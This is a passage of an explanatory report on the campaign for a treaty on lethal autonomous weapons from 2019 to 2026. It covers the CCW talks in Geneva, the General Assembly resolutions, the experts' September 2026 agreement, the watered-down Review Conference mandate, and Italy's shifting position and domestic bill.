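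Latella gave opinions in other messages. In one, Latella wrote that computer scientists should play a more active part in discussions of AI, cyber attacks and nuclear weapons. In another, Latella warmly recommended an article on cyber risks to American nuclear forces as one of the clearest they had read. When passing on a statement by Italy's Accademia dei Lincei about tactical nuclear weapons, Latella stressed the role of information technology in conflicts and their possible escalation. All three comments concern nuclear risk. The nearest thing to a comment on autonomous weapons is a wry line in *su The Guardian*, above a November 2022 *Guardian* article about controlling armed robots. Latella remarked that people had said these things again and again, but that repetition helps, "perhaps, who knows" (in translation).

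For some time Latella's signature also carried a 1986 quotation from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In it, Weizenbaum complained that colleagues speak too readily of computers that "understand" or "decide", and urged them to keep asking how their work will finally be used. Choosing this quotation for his signature is better evidence of Latella's outlook than forwarding a link.

The Red Cross position that Latella circulated in May 2021 went further towards a treaty than anything Latella wrote alone in these years. The organisation recommended binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and restrict the rest. Latella added no comment. As a promoter of the 2019 appeal, Latella may well have welcomed the proposal, but the message does not show whether they agreed with its details.

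## What became of the treaty demand, 2019–2026

As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed to negotiate one. On 21 November the CCW states gave themselves two more years to work on an "instrument", a diplomatic term for almost any agreed text, legally binding or not. Italy, whose position the 2019 appeal aimed to change, now supports a binding treaty, though probably with a narrower ban than the promoters wanted.

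### The talks in Geneva and the consensus rule

The CCW states set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which create no new legal duties. *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini’s statement at the Meeting of the Group*, from the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, describes them as recommendations.

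The group's work depends on its mandate, the written instruction it receives from the CCW states. In December 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). These elements are possible parts of an agreement, such as a description of the weapons and rules on human control. Leaving the legal nature open allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help draft its possible contents without conceding anything, and postponed the main dispute for three years.

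The states wanted the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament. The group needed until September 2026 to finish.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any one of the 128 CCW states can stop a decision. This favours governments that want no new rules, because if talks fail, armies can go on developing the weapons and supporters of a treaty get nothing. Supporters therefore tend to accept weaker wording each time a state objects, so one delegation that waits can shape the result more than dozens that argue for a treaty.

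The rule can also prevent debate altogether. The annual CCW meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They did set the dates for 2026.

### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly in 2023. It decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but a resolution of this kind is not binding. That October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for new international rules by 2026. The following month the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria had introduced and Italy co-sponsored, according to Atlas of Wars. The states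 expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. They did not call for negotiations, but Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo thought the vote was a step towards them.

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025.

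ICRAC took part in this process as well as in the Geneva talks. In 2024 it sent Guterres its recommendations on autonomous weapons, and in April 2025 it sent its views on military AI more broadly. ICRAC reports that at the May consultations Peter Asaro spoke for the committee about ethics and another member, Matthew Breay Bolton, about security. Both subjects get more attention in New York than in Geneva, where talks are held under the CCW, which is primarily a humanitarian law treaty. Panama later complained that the experts' final report in Geneva had left out ethical considerations.

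### Three groups of states

In their 2025 report, Battistelli and colleagues sort states into those that oppose binding bans, those that want a total ban and those that favour a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Many delegations gave reasons for their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of the meeting.

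Russia is the clearest opponent of binding bans. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law already fully applies to weapons that use AI. The delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and expected the weapons to reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how.

That last condition is the weak point. If every government defines control for itself, one army may require an operator to study each target, another may give the operator only two seconds to cancel an attack, and both can say that they obey the law. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In January 2026, Battistelli similarly replied to Russia and the United States that the principles of humanitarian law are necessary but too general to be enough on their own.

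The United States took a softer line at the meeting. Its delegate praised the experts' work and asked for more time to settle how existing law applies and when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. The delegate also proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The gaps in the text are real but not much of a reason to delay negotiations, since France also wanted more work on reviews of modified weapons and was still willing to start negotiating. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, Washington largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls.

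India also wanted the group to keep deliberating. It worried that new rules could stigmatise emerging technologies and hamper peaceful research, and said that states face different "security realities". A country with a hostile neighbour will be reluctant to give up a weapon that the neighbour may keep.

A total ban is closest to what the Italian promoters asked for in 2019, and it has the advantage of being simple. Its supporters have become harder to distinguish from the two-tier group. Austria had joined the call for a ban by April 2018, but in September 2026 it asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", which implies that some autonomous weapons would remain legal.

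France and Italy favour the two-tier approach. Switzerland wants a binding instrument too, but would accept one that combines legal duties with political commitments. The two-tier approach can allow missile-defence batteries, which many governments own and few would give up, while still banning weapons that strike indiscriminately. But humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a first tier that covers only weapons that could never comply with that law would mostly restate it, and nearly all the new protection would have to come from the rules in the second tier.

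### The experts' agreement of September 2026

The experts reached consensus on their elements during the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had kept the talks going with a "rolling text", a draft that the group revised from session to session.

The agreed elements include a characterisation of autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said had "long eluded" the group. They also affirm that humanitarian law applies, require "control and human judgment" so that users comply with it, and set out measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. They require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. France's delegate saw the two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations in the text.

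This is closer to the appeal than anything the CCW states had agreed on before, but the text is not binding and its wording on control is loose. Italy's delegate described it as allowing people to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who launches the tank-hunting drone arguably has indirect control. On that reading, the elements would permit a weapon that the appeal's promoters wanted to ban.

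Supporters of a treaty had also lost much of what they wanted during the negotiations. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment. France wanted more work on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits matter because a commander's advance decision means little if the software can later revise it.

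The Italian mission's *The 128 States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2026) nonetheless called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. The experts left the next step to the Review Conference, which the CCW states hold about every five years.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 22 October, 50 states, among them Italy, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny, the Irish-led group wanted the experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. Support grew after the conference opened on 16 November. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

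Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, followed the closed-door drafting closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 shrank over two nights. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

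| Time | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Both the negotiations and the treaty were in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Most of the new rules |
| Friday night | an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A fully binding protocol |
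| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions | Formal negotiations and a commitment to prohibitions |

The states adopted the phrase "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". "Elaborate" can describe almost any joint drafting, so it did not commit them to bargaining over an agreement, as "negotiate" would have. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

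Accounts differ on who else was responsible. *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità* (Haski 2026) says that the United States, Russia and Israel prevented a ban that more than a hundred countries wanted. This overstates what was at stake, since the conference was deciding on a mandate to negotiate, not on a ban. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge 2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but in his account of the final hours only Russia objects. The evidence against Russia is therefore the strongest. The United States seems mainly to have weakened the text earlier, in September and during the conference week. The *Guardian* reports that Israel opposed a timetable but gives no reasons. The United Kingdom did not join the October call either.

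Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who had spoken for ICRAC at the CCW in 2018, called the result a "damp squib outcome" that threatened human control.

Nakamitsu has a point, since each mandate has gone further than the last. The states were to work on "possible measures" from 2021, on "elements of an instrument" from 2023 and now on the instrument itself, with 2028 as the target. But the critics are right in their main objection, that the new mandate does not promise a treaty and leaves every state a veto over the result. Unless Russia changes its position, two more years of drafting are likely to end the same way.

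Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue must now look outside the CCW. Landmines offer a precedent. A CCW conference agreed only on limited rules in 1996, and some states negotiated a full ban elsewhere the next year. China, Russia and the United States never joined that ban. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks, because parallel forums could deepen divisions. South Korea stressed that all major states needed to stay involved. Panama mentioned another possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which covers proposals for new protocols. Panama also suggested cutting the CCW group's meetings to five days a year if states only wanted to repeat old discussions.

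Delay in any forum gives armies more time to come to rely on autonomous weapons, and governments will then find it harder to give them up. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armies have already used drones that strike on their own in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

### Italy's position

In 2018 the Italian government still considered a ban premature. By 2024 it supported the two-tier approach. The Italian mission's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Ambassador Leonardo Bencini telling the experts, apparently in August 2024, that an instrument "should eventually be an Additional Protocol" to the CCW. In September 2025 the mission's *Italy’s Participation in the Second 2025 Session* again placed norms "towards an Additional Protocol" at the core of Italy's position. Italy and other states also presented a working paper on the human element that year.

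The word "eventually" gave Italy a lot of latitude, which it used for a while. On 31 August 2026 the delegation supported "prohibitions and regulations", according to the mission's *Italy's Participation in the Opening of the Second 2026 Session* (2026). A week later, in the statement published as *Preparatory Committee of the Seventh Review Conference* (2026), Italy looked forward to agreeing on "further steps" without saying that these should be negotiations. At the same meeting, its delegate admitted that Italy had begun the process with "a higher level of ambition".

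By October Italy had signed the call for a negotiating mandate. In November it was among the countries that wanted binding negotiations to finish within a year, while remaining open to an instrument with non-binding parts. This comes from a provisional count by Stop Killer Robots, which Cavalli (2026) cites through Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*.

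The Italian government has thus done much of what the researchers asked in 2019, but no known evidence shows that their appeal caused the change. France also changed its position, refusing negotiations in April 2018 and signing the same call as Italy in October 2026, and an appeal to the Italian government can hardly explain that. Italian campaigners may have helped to keep the subject under discussion in Rome, but a wider shift among European governments is at least as plausible a cause.

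Italy's version of the demand is also weaker than the appeal's. The promoters wanted to ban weapons that escape meaningful human control, while Italy wants to ban those that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Under Italy's version, a precise weapon might be legal under suitable rules even if no human decides on each attack. Italy also insists on the CCW as the right forum, which means accepting a process in which Russia can block the protocol Italy says it wants.

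### The Italian campaign in 2026

Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo and Archivio Disarmo held a public meeting in the Senate on 15 January 2026, ten months before the Review Conference. Tino Magni, a senator from the Greens and Left Alliance (AVS), hosted it. According to Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026), the organisers wanted to reach members of parliament from all parties and press Italy to play an active part in future negotiations.

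The physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi said it was ethically unacceptable for a machine to decide in place of a person, but acknowledged that states at war might see an advantage in it. Riccardo Noury of Amnesty International Italy spoke about victims' struggle to obtain justice when no human is directly responsible. Battistelli proposed a two-stage treaty that would first regulate research and development of military AI and later ban the use of systems without meaningful human control. This unusual order would address the weapons before armies depend on them, but laboratories are harder to inspect than battlefields, and much of the research also has civilian uses.

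The organisers do not list Latella as a speaker, and no comment by Latella has been found on the meeting, the 2026 Geneva talks or the Italian bill described below.

After the Review Conference, Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo called the new mandate "watered down" (in translation) and pointed out that more than 95 states had been ready for a treaty. The Italian government had already presented bill no. 2028 on national defence on 10 September. The bill includes an article on uncrewed military aircraft and ships, and the Senate's research service describes the aircraft as under "remote or autonomous" control (in translation).

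Cavalli sees a contradiction between this bill and Italy's stance in Geneva, but it is less sharp than it looks. A drone or ship that navigates without a pilot is an autonomous weapon only if it also selects and attacks targets, and the bill places uncrewed ships under a naval officer even when they operate autonomously. Still, a government that wants binding international rules could easily write a limit on attacks into its own law. Neither Italy's 2025 law on AI nor the EU's AI Act provides that limit, since the first exempts the armed forces' national defence activities and the second exempts systems for exclusively military use.

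Magni and two other AVS senators, Peppe De Cristofaro and Ilaria Cucchi, have proposed amendments that would exclude weapons able to select and strike targets without meaningful human control, and require parliamentary committees to approve every new purchase programme by a two-thirds majority. The first amendment would give the appeal's central demand legal force in Italy without waiting for Russia or other countries. The second would give the opposition considerable power over all military spending, which makes it harder for a government to accept.

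Magni's involvement links the amendments to the January meeting but does not show that the campaign drafted them. At the start of December 2026, the bill was still at its first reading, before the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee, and the amendments were only proposals.
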